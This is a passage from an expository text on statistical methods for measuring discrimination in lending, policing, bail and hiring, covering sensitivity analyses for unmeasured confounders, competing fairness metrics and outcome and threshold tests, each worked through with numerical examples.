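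Suppose officers stop 100 people from each of two groups, all with identical recorded facts. Twenty people from group A and 40 from group B seem nervous, which officers do not record. Officers frisk exactly those people. One in ten of those frisked has a weapon, and nobody else does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Frisked (all the nervous people) | 20 | 40 |
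| Weapons found | 2 | 4 |
| Risk according to the model | 10% | 10% |
| True average risk | 2% | 4% |

The model assigns a 10% risk to all 200 people because the success rate is 10% in both groups. Officers seem to frisk group B twice as often at equal risk, though they applied one sensible rule to everyone. This is omitted-variable bias again, now entering through the risk estimate. A better prediction method would not remove it, because nobody recorded the nervousness. The sensitivity analysis examines how large the bias could be.

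### When no single number is enough

The method averages the gap between two groups over all levels of risk. If one group does worse at every level, any average will show that. In New York, Black and Hispanic people both did worse than White people at every level. But officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people when risk was low, and less often when it was high.

Suppose officers frisk 40% of group A and 50% of group B at low risk, but 70% of group A and 60% of group B at high risk. If 80% of all the people they stop are low-risk, the average gap is

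0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points

against group B. If only 20% are low-risk, the gap is 6 points against group A, although the officers treat each kind of person exactly as before. And if group B is mostly low-risk while group A is mostly high-risk, most members of both groups can truthfully complain that officers frisk them more often than equally risky members of the other group.

Jung and colleagues know of no court that has resolved this ambiguity and no other research that found such a reversal. They cite an older study of college admissions in which the preference for underrepresented minorities was largest among applicants with SAT scores between 1200 and 1300. The preference was smaller at lower scores but did not reverse at any score. Analysts can avoid being misled by plotting the decision rate against risk for each group before they report an average.

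### Inferring the decision that people deserve

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose a method that does not need outcome data. They borrow the philosophical idea of desert, meaning what a person deserves for their actions, efforts or abilities. In their model, every applicant has an unobservable "desert decision", the one that a fair process would have made. They treat the recorded decision as an error-prone measurement of the desert decision, and define the degree of unfairness as the probability that the two differ.

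Zhang and colleagues make several assumptions to infer the deserved decisions from the recorded ones. Among people who match on the legitimate facts, the deserved decision must not depend on group. Unfairness must go in one direction, so that members of the disadvantaged group never get a favorable decision they don't deserve and members of the advantaged group are never denied one they do. Some fact must also affect which decision people deserve but not how often the decision maker departs from that decision.

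In the example below, that fact is whether an applicant has savings, and group B is the disadvantaged group.

| | A: approved | B: approved | Deserve approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 82% | 60% | 80% |
| Without savings | 46% | 30% | 40% |

An analyst sees only the two middle columns. The lender wrongly refuses the same share of deserving group B applicants with or without savings. Group B's approval rate doubles with savings, so the share who deserve approval must also double. Similarly, group A's refusal rate falls from 54% to 18%, so the share who deserve refusal must fall by two thirds. Both conditions hold only if 40% of applicants without savings and 80% of those with savings deserve approval. The lender must therefore be refusing a quarter of the deserving applicants in group B and approving a tenth of the undeserving ones in group A. If the four kinds of applicant are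 equally common, 9.5% of all decisions are unfair.

This is an ingenious use of limited data, and it suits hiring, where employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Zhang and colleagues apply it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. The experimenters assigned the names at random, so applicants with White-sounding and Black-sounding names should be equally deserving.

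The assumptions are harder to accept for ordinary records. The assumption about direction specifies in advance which group can suffer discrimination, which many tests are supposed to determine. If the records omit a fact that the lender rightly considers and that differs between the groups, the first assumption also fails, and omitted-variable bias returns. Zhang and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis for cases where the assumptions fail.

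The method also relies on the analyst to decide which facts are legitimate. The earlier lender that looked only at postcode approved 80% of applicants from the north and 40% from the south, though postcode did not predict repayment. If the analyst lists postcode as a legitimate fact, then by this method 80% of northerners and 40% of southerners deserve loans, and every decision was fair. A risk-adjusted regression would detect the problem, because it uses repayment records to check whether postcode predicts repayment.

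## How much an unmeasured variable could change the result

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to change a study's conclusion. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues (1959) replied with a famous early sensitivity analysis in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Smokers had about nine times non-smokers' risk of lung cancer. If smoking didn't cause lung cancer, a gene could produce that ratio only by being at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of such a gene.

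The omitted-variable formula gives a similar answer for lending. The bias equals the missing fact's effect on approval multiplied by the difference between groups in how common that fact is. The table applies this formula to the adjusted gaps of 2 points in recent mortgage data and 8 points in the Boston study. It shows how large the difference would have to be, among applicants who match on everything recorded, to account for each gap.

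| Effect of the hidden fact on approval | Difference needed to explain 2 points | Difference needed to explain 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | 80 points |
| 20 points | 10 points | 40 points |
| 40 points | 5 points | 20 points |

Unrecorded savings could plausibly account for a gap of 2 points. It is much harder to believe that an unrecorded fact accounts for a gap of 8 points, because a fact worth 20 points to an applicant would have to be 40 points less common among Black and Hispanic applicants than among White applicants with the same credit history, debts and wealth.

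### An unseen factor in police frisks

Risk-adjusted regression needs a more elaborate calculation, because an unrecorded fact can distort the risk estimates as well as the comparison. Evasive answers, for example, may both prompt a frisk and be a real sign of a weapon. In 2019, Jung and colleagues adapted a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin had published in 1983. The analyst imagines a single unseen yes-or-no factor and chooses values for three things:

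- how much the factor raises the odds of a frisk
- how much it raises the odds that a frisk would find a weapon
- how common it is in each group

The analyst can't get these values from the records and has to assume them, but can then calculate everything else from the records. Suppose officers frisk half of a group of people with the same recorded facts, and 2% of those frisks find a weapon. The analyst assumes that half of the group gave evasive answers, and that evasiveness triples both the odds of being frisked and the odds that a frisk finds a weapon.

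Officers must then have frisked about 63% of the evasive people and 37% of the others, since those are the only rates that average 50% and have odds in a ratio of three to one. Evasive people therefore make up 63% of those frisked. For 2% of frisks to find a weapon, the risk of having one must be about 2.6% for evasive people and 0.9% for the others. Most of the people officers did not frisk were not evasive, so the true average risk in that group is only about 1.5%, compared with the 2% in the original model for everybody.

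The analyst repeats this for every set of recorded facts, then refits the risk-adjusted regression with the corrected risks. Jung and colleagues searched a grid of values for the smallest and largest disparities. They put no limit on how common or rare the factor could be in each group, but assumed that it never lowered either odds and at most tripled them.

The estimates go wrong when an unmeasured factor varies within a group and officers respond to it. A factor that everyone in one group has and nobody in the other has is not the worst case, because the risk model includes race and would pick up the factor's effect on risk from race alone.

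### Why tripled odds, and what followed

Analysts need to justify any limit they set on the influence of an unmeasured variable. Jung and colleagues mention two common ways to do this. One is to estimate the effect of a known missing variable from other research, and the other is to assume that no unmeasured variable matters more than the strongest recorded yes-or-no variable. They instead tested their limit on simulated stops, where they knew the true disparities.

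Twenty yes-or-no items were deleted from the simulated data, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer". Officers rely on these items to establish the legal basis for a stop, so omitting them should seriously affect the estimates. When the analysis allowed an unmeasured variable to triple the odds, the range of estimates easily included the true disparities for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

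Removing the items barely changed the estimates. An omitted item can bias the estimates much only if it is fairly common and related to race, frisks and weapons. Furtive movements were only weakly related to weapons, suspicious objects were informative but rare, and most of the items were only moderately correlated with race.

On the real New York data, with the same limit, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than equally risky White pedestrians, even when the analysis allowed for different policies in different places.

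The test gives good reason to think that an ordinary omission would not overturn the result, but it is weaker evidence about factors the form doesn't record. Officers complete the form after the stop, and a tone of voice or a hand moving toward a pocket could have influenced them more than anything they recorded. Such a cue would change the result only if it also predicted whether the person had a weapon.

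### Bounding the average error in the risk estimates

The later version of the work replaces the imaginary factor with a single number, ε, which limits the average gap between true and estimated risk:

average of |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε

The function *sens*, in the rar software package, returns the largest and smallest disparities that are consistent with the data and a chosen ε. In the earlier example of nervous pedestrians, the model gave all 200 people a 10% risk, but the true risk was 10% for the 60 nervous people and zero for the other 140. The average gap between estimated and true risk was therefore 140 × 10 / 200, or 7 percentage points. An analyst who set ε at 7 points would allow for the possibility that the officers had done nothing wrong.

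The records rule out many patterns of error. If 2% of the frisks in a group found a weapon, the average true risk of the people frisked must be close to 2%, so errors in their estimated risks must roughly cancel out. The records don't show the average risk of people who were not frisked, so the program tries different values for it in each group. For each value, it finds the individual risks that would change the disparity most. This takes a few seconds for more than a million stops.

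For New York, Jung and colleagues used an average error of 0.7 percentage points in estimated risk as a demanding value, because it matched a simulation with severe confounding. The average risk was 1.7%, so this error is over two-fifths of it. Results were less robust in precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped were not White than they were citywide. In those precincts, an average error of that size could have reversed the disparity or hidden one about ten times larger than the estimate.

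The results for those precincts are fragile partly because ε is an average over everyone stopped. If White people make up 2% of the stops and all the error is in their risks, an overall average error of 0.7 points allows an average error of 35 points for them.

A single limit on the average error is easier to explain to a police chief or a judge than three parameters. It also allows for rare but enormous errors. For example, an officer may see the handle of a gun on someone whose recorded facts suggest almost no risk. One such person has little effect on the average. Some other methods limit the error in each person's odds, so they would need an extremely loose limit to allow for this person, and the resulting range would be too wide to be useful.

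### The robustness value

For an ordinary linear regression, *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020), gives the most convenient summary. It describes a hidden variable with two numbers. The first is the share the variable would explain of the variation in decisions that group membership and the controls leave unexplained. The second is the share it would explain of the variation in group membership that the controls leave unexplained.

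The robustness value, RV, is the size that both shares would need to reach to bring the estimated gap to zero:

RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = |t| / √df

Here t is the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. If t is 4 and df is 10,000, then f is 4 / 100 = 0.04 and the robustness value is about 3.9%.

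A hidden variable that explained 3.9% of the leftover variation in both decisions and group membership would therefore wipe out the estimate. One that explained less than 3.9% of both could not. A variable could still do it by explaining more of one and less of the other, because the bias, measured in standard errors, is

√df × √[D × G / (1 − G)]

where D is the share for decisions and G the share for group membership. A variable that explained 16% of decisions and 1% of group membership would also produce a bias of about 4 standard errors. To make the result merely lose statistical significance at the usual 5% level, shares of about 2% each would be enough.

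A t-statistic of 4 is strong evidence against chance, but with enough data, even a weak association produces a large t-statistic. A t-statistic of 4 with 100 degrees of freedom gives a robustness value of 33%, while a t-statistic of 40 in a linear regression on 2.4 million mortgage applications would give only about 2.5%.

The first hypothetical lender did not discriminate. Its raw gap of 18 points, among 2,000 applicants, has a t-statistic of about 8.9 and a robustness value of 18%. Payment history explains about 36% of the variation in approvals that group membership leaves unexplained, and 10% of the variation in group membership. With those shares, the formula gives a bias of 8.9 standard errors, which is the entire gap. An omitted variable can therefore account for a whole gap even when the robustness value looks high.

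### Using recorded variables as a benchmark

Whether 3.9% is a lot depends on which variables might be missing. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the hidden variable with a recorded one. If income is the strongest control and explains 1% of the leftover variation in both decisions and group membership, a hidden variable would have to be about four times as strong as income to eliminate the gap.

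"Making Sense of Sensitivity" uses the example of a survey of people from Darfur, in which those injured in attacks were more favorable to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. The paper uses gender as the benchmark because attackers had targeted women for particular kinds of violence. It calculates that a confounder three times as strong as gender would not have removed the association.

Comparing an unmeasured variable with recorded ones helps only if the unmeasured variable is no more important than those recorded. The public mortgage data lack credit scores, which might matter much more than income. Showing that an unmeasured variable would have to be twice as strong as income to change the result would therefore have given little reassurance.

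Jung and colleagues did not use this method for frisks because it would compare a regression that controls for estimated risk with one that controls for both estimated and true risk. They wanted to compare the first regression with one that controls for true risk alone. Controlling for both gives the same result as controlling for true risk alone only if estimated risk has no further connection with frisks once true risk is known. That is implausible when officers put too much weight on things like furtive movements.

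### Judging by how much the estimate moved

Economists more often use an idea from Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber (2005). They reasoned that if researchers recorded a random selection of the relevant variables, the ones they missed should be about as important as the ones they recorded. An analyst can then ask how much more important the missing variables would have to be than the recorded ones to change the result.

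Emily Oster (2019) turned this into a widely used calculation, based on how much the estimate changes when the analyst adds the recorded controls and how much more of the variation in decisions the regression then explains. A simplified version is

true gap ≈ G₁ − δ × (G₀ − G₁) × (M − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

G₀ and G₁ are the gaps before and after adding the controls, and R₀ and R₁ are the shares of the variation in decisions that the corresponding regressions explain. M is the share that a regression with every relevant variable would explain, and δ is the importance of the missing variables relative to the recorded ones.

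Suppose adding controls reduces a gap from 18 points to 8 and raises the share of variation explained from 5% to 30%. Let M be the share that would be explained if the unmeasured variables were also included. Oster suggests setting M at 1.3 times the share explained with the controls, which gives 39% here. If δ is 1, meaning the unmeasured variables are as strongly related to group membership as the controls are, the true gap is 8 − 10 × 9/25, or 4.4 points. The true gap would be zero if δ were about 2.2. Researchers commonly treat a result as robust if δ would have to exceed 1 to bring the gap to zero.

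The method can be badly wrong if the missing variables push the estimate in the opposite direction from the recorded ones. The lender that considered both payment history and self-employment had a raw gap of 9 points, which grew to 18 when the analyst controlled for self-employment alone. With any positive δ, the formula puts the true gap above 18 points, when it was actually zero.

Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, object to using 1 as the benchmark for Oster's δ. They imagine a large set of relevant variables, of which a researcher observes a random half. Any measure of the relative importance of missing and recorded variables should then be close to 1. They prove that δ can instead approach any number, unless the recorded controls are unrelated to the missing variables.

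Oster's δ uses only the part of the missing variables that the recorded ones can't predict, but makes no matching adjustment to the recorded ones. This is a problem unless the missing variables are uncorrelated with the recorded ones, which is unrealistic in lending, where income, savings and credit history are all correlated.

Diegert and colleagues add a second requirement, that the measure should be below 1 when researchers observe most of the variables and above 1 when they miss most of them. Oster's δ and the original measure by Altonji and colleagues don't meet this requirement. Cinelli and Hazlett's measures meet both requirements, as do those that Diegert and colleagues propose in a companion paper. A check that treated 22 variables from a real economic dataset as the complete set gave results consistent with the theory.

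The criticism matters because the method is widely used. Diegert and colleagues counted 19 papers discussing Oster's work in the five leading economics journals in 2024 and 2025, and 12 of them ran the calculation. They acknowledge that their thought experiment does not describe how anyone collects data. A measure that meets their requirements may still have an unrealistic benchmark, but a value of 1 will have its stated meaning.

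### When a machine-learning model does the adjusting

A linear regression assumes that each control has a simple, steady effect. Many analysts now use machine learning to adjust for controls, so that the effect of income, for example, can depend on age and debt. Victor Chernozhukov, Carlos Cinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Long Story Short*, extend the omitted-variable formula to these estimators. The bias can be no larger than

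S × C₁ × C₂

where S is a scale factor that the analyst estimates from the recorded data. C₁ depends on how much of the leftover variation in the outcome the hidden variables would explain. C₂ depends on how much they would add to what the controls reveal about the treatment, which in a discrimination study is group membership. The analyst still has to judge only two strengths, however complicated the model is, and can again compare them with those of recorded variables.

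In one example, Chernozhukov and colleagues examine whether eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, increases wealth. Workers at generous firms may be both more likely to have a plan and better off for other reasons. The estimated effect remained positive under the amounts of confounding the researchers considered plausible. The method would work the same way for a gap in approvals, though flexible adjustment removes only the errors from assuming the wrong shape for the relationships between variables.

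### Methods made for fairness measures

Researchers have also developed sensitivity analyses for fairness measures of predictive models. One measure is counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to make the same prediction for a person as it would have if the person's race or sex had been different. Calculating it requires a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others, and analysts usually assume that the diagram leaves out no common causes.

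In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) let hidden causes create correlations between variables that a causal diagram treats as separate, then calculated how much this could change a supposedly fair model's predictions. They tested the method on records of American law students and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. Models built to be counterfactually fair could be unfair once hidden causes were allowed, and the possible unfairness grew with the size of the correlation allowed.

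*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Yewon Byun and colleagues, 2024) studies who receives a scarce treatment. Doctors choose whom to treat partly from things they know about patients that are not in the data, so risk estimates based on the records of treated and untreated patients can be wrong. Records from before the treatment existed don't have this problem, because nobody had yet chosen whom to treat.

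Suppose 100 in every 1,000 patients from each of two groups went to hospital before a new drug arrived. Doctors then give the drug to 200 of every 1,000 patients in each group. Of the 800 in each group who are untreated, 60 in group A and 80 in group B go to hospital. If the underlying risk has not changed, about 40 of group A's treated patients and 20 of group B's would have gone to hospital without the drug. Doctors therefore gave the drug to about 40% of the patients who needed it in group A and 20% in group B, whatever unrecorded facts guided them.

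Byun and colleagues used earlier records to put bounds on treatment rates for high-risk patients. They applied their method to Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, and found a racial inequity that hidden confounders could not explain, even if they were as strong as important recorded ones. The method assumes that risk was comparable in the earlier period and the one studied, which is a strong assumption in a pandemic with new variants and vaccines.

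In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Jake Fawkes and colleagues examined several kinds of data flaw together, including mismeasured outcomes and unrepresentative samples. They tested three types of model on 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, and found that even small flaws could greatly change the common fairness measures.

Errors in recorded outcomes can make unequal refusal rates look equal. Suppose two groups each have 800 people recorded as good borrowers, and a model refuses 160 of them in each group, or 20%. If the model also refused 40 good borrowers in group B who were wrongly recorded as bad, the true refusal rate for good borrowers in that group is 200 out of 840, or about 24%.

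Another approach calculates the range of answers the data allow, rather than a single answer. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, first use a program to find causal diagrams that fit the data, and remove any that contradict what experts know. For each remaining diagram, they repeatedly sample possible hidden causes consistent with the records and calculate the fairness measure. The spread of the results gives the range. The method requires categorical data but does not assume linear effects.

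Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The method separates a direct effect of race on the score, an indirect effect through things that race influences, such as a criminal record, and a "spurious" effect from common causes, such as birthplace. They found a positive spurious effect for African-American defendants, meaning that common causes were associated with higher scores. They also found that being old instead of young directly lowered the score.

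These labels are correct only if the diagrams are, and anyone who considers a segregated birthplace part of race would dispute the word "spurious".

### Whether a control belongs in the comparison

All of these methods assess how adding a missing variable would change the result, and they assume that adding it would be right. A simulation in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) shows how much that assumption can matter. Under the paper's proposal, a lender publishes a causal diagram and states which paths from sex to a credit decision are acceptable. An auditor then measures how many decisions would change if sex acted only through the unacceptable paths.

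In one simulation of 10,000 artificial applicants, researchers built in direct discrimination, and 43% of decisions depended on an unacceptable path. They then added hidden confounders of increasing strength, and the lower end of the estimate never fell below about 21%. But testing for hidden confounders did not protect against a wrong diagram. When the researchers left the direct path out of the diagram, the measure fell to 1.2% and missed the discrimination.

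In another version, sex affected decisions only through the debt ratio and the credit score, both of which the lender had declared acceptable. The measure was zero, though the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. Zero is the right result if the lender was entitled to use both as it did. But if the lender gave the debt ratio more weight than its link to repayment justified, the measure misses a disparate impact.

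Grossman and colleagues similarly argue that, in tests for intentional discrimination, researchers who include a control implicitly accept that it is free of racial motivation. For the lender that approved applicants by postcode, a sensitivity analysis would correctly show that a hidden variable as strong as postcode could remove the 20-point gap. The result would be the same whether or not postcode predicted default, and even if the lender had chosen the rule to keep group B out.

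## What common fairness metrics hold constant

People who test predictive models usually report a fairness metric instead of a regression coefficient. The common metrics still compare groups after holding something constant, so choosing a metric means choosing a control. For a loan, each one measures the gap

P(approved | group A, Z) − P(approved | group B, Z)

and the metrics differ only in Z. It can be nothing at all, a list of facts about the applicant, what the applicant would go on to do, or the applicant's estimated risk.

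### Four metrics for one lender

Suppose a lender uses a credit score with two levels. In both groups, 80% of applicants with a high score would repay and 20% of those with a low score would. The lender approves everyone with a high score and nobody else.

| Score | A: applicants | A: would repay | B: applicants | B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (approved) | 800 | 640 | 500 | 400 |
| Low (refused) | 200 | 40 | 500 | 100 |
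| All | 1,000 | 680 | 1,000 | 500 |

The same decisions give very different results under different metrics.

| Metric | What it holds constant | Gap against group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates (demographic parity) | Nothing | 30 points (80% and 50%) |
| Conditional parity | Facts the analyst chooses | Depends on the facts |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | Whether the person would repay | 14 points among those who would repay (94% and 80%), 30 points among those who would not (50% and 20%) |
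| Equal rates at equal risk | The score | 0 |

Demographic parity measures the raw disparity between groups. Conditional parity measures the disparity that remains after adding controls, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary comparison with controls. It would show no gap for the earlier lender that looked at payment history, and none for the one that looked only at postcode, even though postcode did not predict repayment.

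Equalized odds requires two comparisons, one among people who would repay and one among people who would default. A regression of approval on group membership and repayment would combine them into a single gap of about 21 points. Some researchers use a weaker version, equal opportunity, which makes only the comparison among people who would repay. Either version requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, so selective labels are a problem for both.

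The lender can't satisfy all these metrics at once. To approve 94% of the people in group B who would repay, it would have to approve about 353 of B's 500 low-scoring applicants, about 282 of whom would default, while still refusing every low-scoring applicant from group A. Or it could lower group A's approval rate among people who would repay to 80% by refusing 120 of A's high-scoring applicants, 96 of whom would have repaid. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups' true rates differ and predictions are imperfect. The public dispute over the COMPAS risk score was about this conflict.

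Even a test that changes only an applicant's race requires choosing what else to hold constant. In the car-bargaining experiment, Ayres and Siegelman matched their testers on age, education and attractiveness, but not on accent. *Testing discrimination in practice* defends leaving accent unmatched because, it argues, accent is part of what people understand race to be. The researchers could also have let Black and White testers bargain as they naturally would, which would have measured the raw disparity in prices. The chapter considers neither design better, and warns that passing any one fairness test does not show that a system is fair.

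### Comparing people by risk or by outcome

The lender applies one rule to everybody, even though the 14-point gap might suggest that it demands more of good borrowers from group B. The gap arises because repayment depends partly on luck. Of the people who would repay, 6% in group A and 20% in group B have low scores, because group B has more low-scoring applicants and a fifth of them repay anyway. Holding repayment constant therefore leaves a difference in risk between the groups.

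If risk is the right control, controlling for repayment leaves an incomplete-variable problem, because repayment is a noisy record of risk and controlling for it removes only part of a difference in risk. People who prefer to compare outcomes can make the same objection to controlling for the score, since they think the right control is whether someone would actually repay, which the score measures with noise.

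Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalized odds in 2016. They argued that it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better information. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 applicants in each of two groups would repay. Group A's files are detailed, so a model can divide its applicants into 500 with a 90% chance of repaying and 500 with a 30% chance. Group B's files are nearly empty, so the model gives every applicant a 60% chance. A lender that requires a 70% chance will approve half of group A, including 75% of its good borrowers, and nobody from group B. Comparing applicants with equal estimated risk would reveal no disparity, because nobody in group A has the same estimated risk as anyone in group B.

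Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who favor comparing people by risk, accept that accurate scores can still discriminate if their designer ignored useful information. A lender could exclude a group by judging everyone on neighborhood default rates alone. To address this, Jung and colleagues estimate risk from everything on record, whether or not the lender used it. This would expose a lender who ignored useful records, but not one who never collected them.

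Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, apply the outcome comparison to risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. They define discrimination as the coefficient Δ in

score = α + Δ × Black + φ × misconduct + error

where misconduct means what the defendant would do if released. Their argument for this control is partly legal. The law tells judges to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct, so a judge who releases White and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates risks breaking anti-discrimination law. In New York City, a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 8%, than White defendants who would behave the same way.

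Such a gap can come from biased inputs. Arnold and colleagues found that nearly all the inputs they examined, such as previous felony convictions, raised the scores of Black defendants relative to White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But imprecision can also produce a gap. In the example with two score levels, people who would repay have an average score of 76% in group A and 68% in group B, even though the score is equally accurate for both groups. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that doesn't discriminate by their definition will generally still be biased by at least one other.

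### When equal rates make people worse off

The case for using risk is clearest in medicine. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates the risk of diabetes for each of 18,000 people in a national health survey. Earlier research suggested that screening benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%. If doctors screened everyone above that cutoff, they would screen 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of White patients.

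To equalize screening rates without changing the total number of screenings, doctors could screen the riskiest 85% of each group. The risk cutoff would fall to about 1% for White patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would get tests whose burdens outweigh the benefits, and some Asian patients would miss tests that would help them. Equalizing the error rates has a similar effect. Under the single cutoff, screening misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Cutoffs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%, but doctors would screen some low-risk White patients and miss more Asian patients with diabetes.

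This is a strong argument against equal rates in screening, where the patient receives both the benefit and the harm. It applies less easily to lending or bail. A single cutoff for default risk is best for the lender, and the applicants it refuses bear much of the harm from its mistakes. Default also harms borrowers, but the lender's cutoff is not necessarily the point where loans start to harm them.

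Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also describe a case in which they see no single right answer. In a simulated city, 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents have court dates, and a program has $10,000 to spend on rides. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. If the program gets as many people to court as possible, it produces 730 additional appearances, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Requiring half the rides to go to Black residents reduces the total to 710. A city could reasonably accept 20 fewer appearances in exchange for an equal split.

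### Becker's outcome test

Becker's outcome test holds the decision constant and compares later outcomes between groups. A prejudiced lender gives up profit by turning away good customers, so higher profits on its loans to Black borrowers may mean that it holds Black applicants to a stricter standard. The test is attractive because the analyst does not need to know everything the lender saw. The lender in the example passes because 80% of approved applicants in each group repay.

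Bornholz and Heckman objected to Ayres that average repayment rates can mislead, because a lender's standard shows only at the margin, among the people it barely accepts. Suppose a second lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Everyone it approves from group A has a 99% chance. Of those it approves from group B, half have a 99% chance and half a 91% chance, so on average 95% repay. The outcome test suggests that the lender holds group B to a lower standard, although it applies the same 90% threshold to both groups.

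Now suppose the lender raises the standard for group B alone to 95%. It then refuses the applicants with a 91% chance of repaying, so the repayment rate in group B rises to 99%, equal to A's. The test, which flagged the lender when it was fair, no longer does so even though the lender now discriminates. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality, because the averages include people well above the cutoff as well as those close to it.

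### Estimating the cutoff

One solution is to estimate each group's cutoff directly. Camelia Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel did this with the threshold test, which they applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. The test estimates the cutoff from how often officers search a group's members and how often those searches find something. It needs both rates, and the analyst must also assume a shape for the distribution of risk.

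Suppose the risk of carrying contraband is spread evenly between zero and some maximum m, and officers search everyone whose risk is above a cutoff t. The share of people they search is then (m − t) / m, and the share of searches that find contraband is (m + t) / 2.

| | Searched | Searches that succeed | Implied maximum risk | Implied cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 19% | 20% | 18% |
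| Group B | 60% | 21% | 30% | 12% |

Searches of group B succeed slightly more often, so the outcome test suggests that officers are harsher on group A. The threshold test instead shows that officers require much less suspicion to search members of group B. Simoiu and colleagues also found that officers in North Carolina generally required less suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers than White drivers.

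The estimated cutoffs, and therefore the conclusion, depend on the assumed shape of the risk distribution. The real test uses a more flexible curve and combines information from many police departments, but it still depends on an assumed shape because nobody observes the risk of drivers whom officers did not search.

Another solution is to compare decision makers who see similar cases. In the earlier example of three bail judges, the strict judge released 70% of defendants, of whom 20% committed misconduct, and the average judge released 80%, of whom 23% did. Per 100 defendants, the strict judge's releases led to 14 cases of misconduct and the average judge's to 18.4. If the average judge released everyone the strict judge would have released and 10 more, those 10 account for the additional 4.4 cases, a misconduct rate of 44%. An analyst can calculate this rate for each race. If the rate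 were 30% for Black defendants and 44% for White defendants, the judges would appear to be detaining Black defendants at lower levels of risk.

### When the margin itself misleads

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, ask whether the test would work even if researchers knew the outcomes at the margin perfectly. In their model, a judge releases a defendant when

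expected misconduct ≤ cost of detention + bias

Bias here means that the judge adjusts the cutoff for a group because of a taste for treating that group better or worse. Detention can harm the defendant's job and family, which the judge may know about even if the researcher doesn't.

Suppose a judge releases defendants with jobs if their risk is no more than 30%, and those without jobs if it is no more than 20%, regardless of race. Half the defendants of each race have jobs. But risk is distributed differently by race, so the mix of people with and without jobs at the release thresholds also differs by race.

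| Defendants at the margin | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With jobs (30% risk) | 40 | 10 |
| Without jobs (20% risk) | 10 | 40 |
| Average misconduct | 28% | 22% |

The test would find the judge stricter with group B, though race played no part in the decisions. Omitted-variable bias usually requires the missing fact to differ between groups, but here employment is equally common in both. Canay and colleagues show that in a model this flexible, the test can also find no bias when the judge is biased, or find bias against one group when the judge is biased against the other.

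The test is provably valid under a stricter model, in which the cutoff may differ between judges and between races, but not with anything else that the researcher cannot see. A bank that cares only about profit may come close to meeting this assumption, but a judge who worries about defendants losing their jobs does not. The basic threshold test makes much the same assumption, since it gives each group one cutoff per police department.

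The criticism applies to an influential 2018 study of bail by Arnold, Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who allowed for judges weighing unseen factors but still interpreted differences at the margin as bias. Canay and colleagues note that researchers can avoid the problem by asking a different question, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did later.

### What auditors have to hold constant

Rules for auditors also determine what is controlled for, though seldom in those terms. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to validate the procedure, usually by showing that it is related to the job.

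The ratio holds nothing constant. If two employers hired at the same rates as the earlier lenders approved loans, the employer that used payment history would have a ratio of 77% (60/78), and the employer that used postcode would have a ratio of 74% (56/76). Both would fail by similar margins, and only the validation would show that one of them had a good reason.

A ratio of acceptance rates can also hide a difference or magnify it. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer that accepts 99% of one group and 96% of another passes easily with a ratio of 97%, though it rejects the second group four times as often. An employer that accepts 2% and 1.5% fails with a ratio of 75%, though the gap is half a percentage point.

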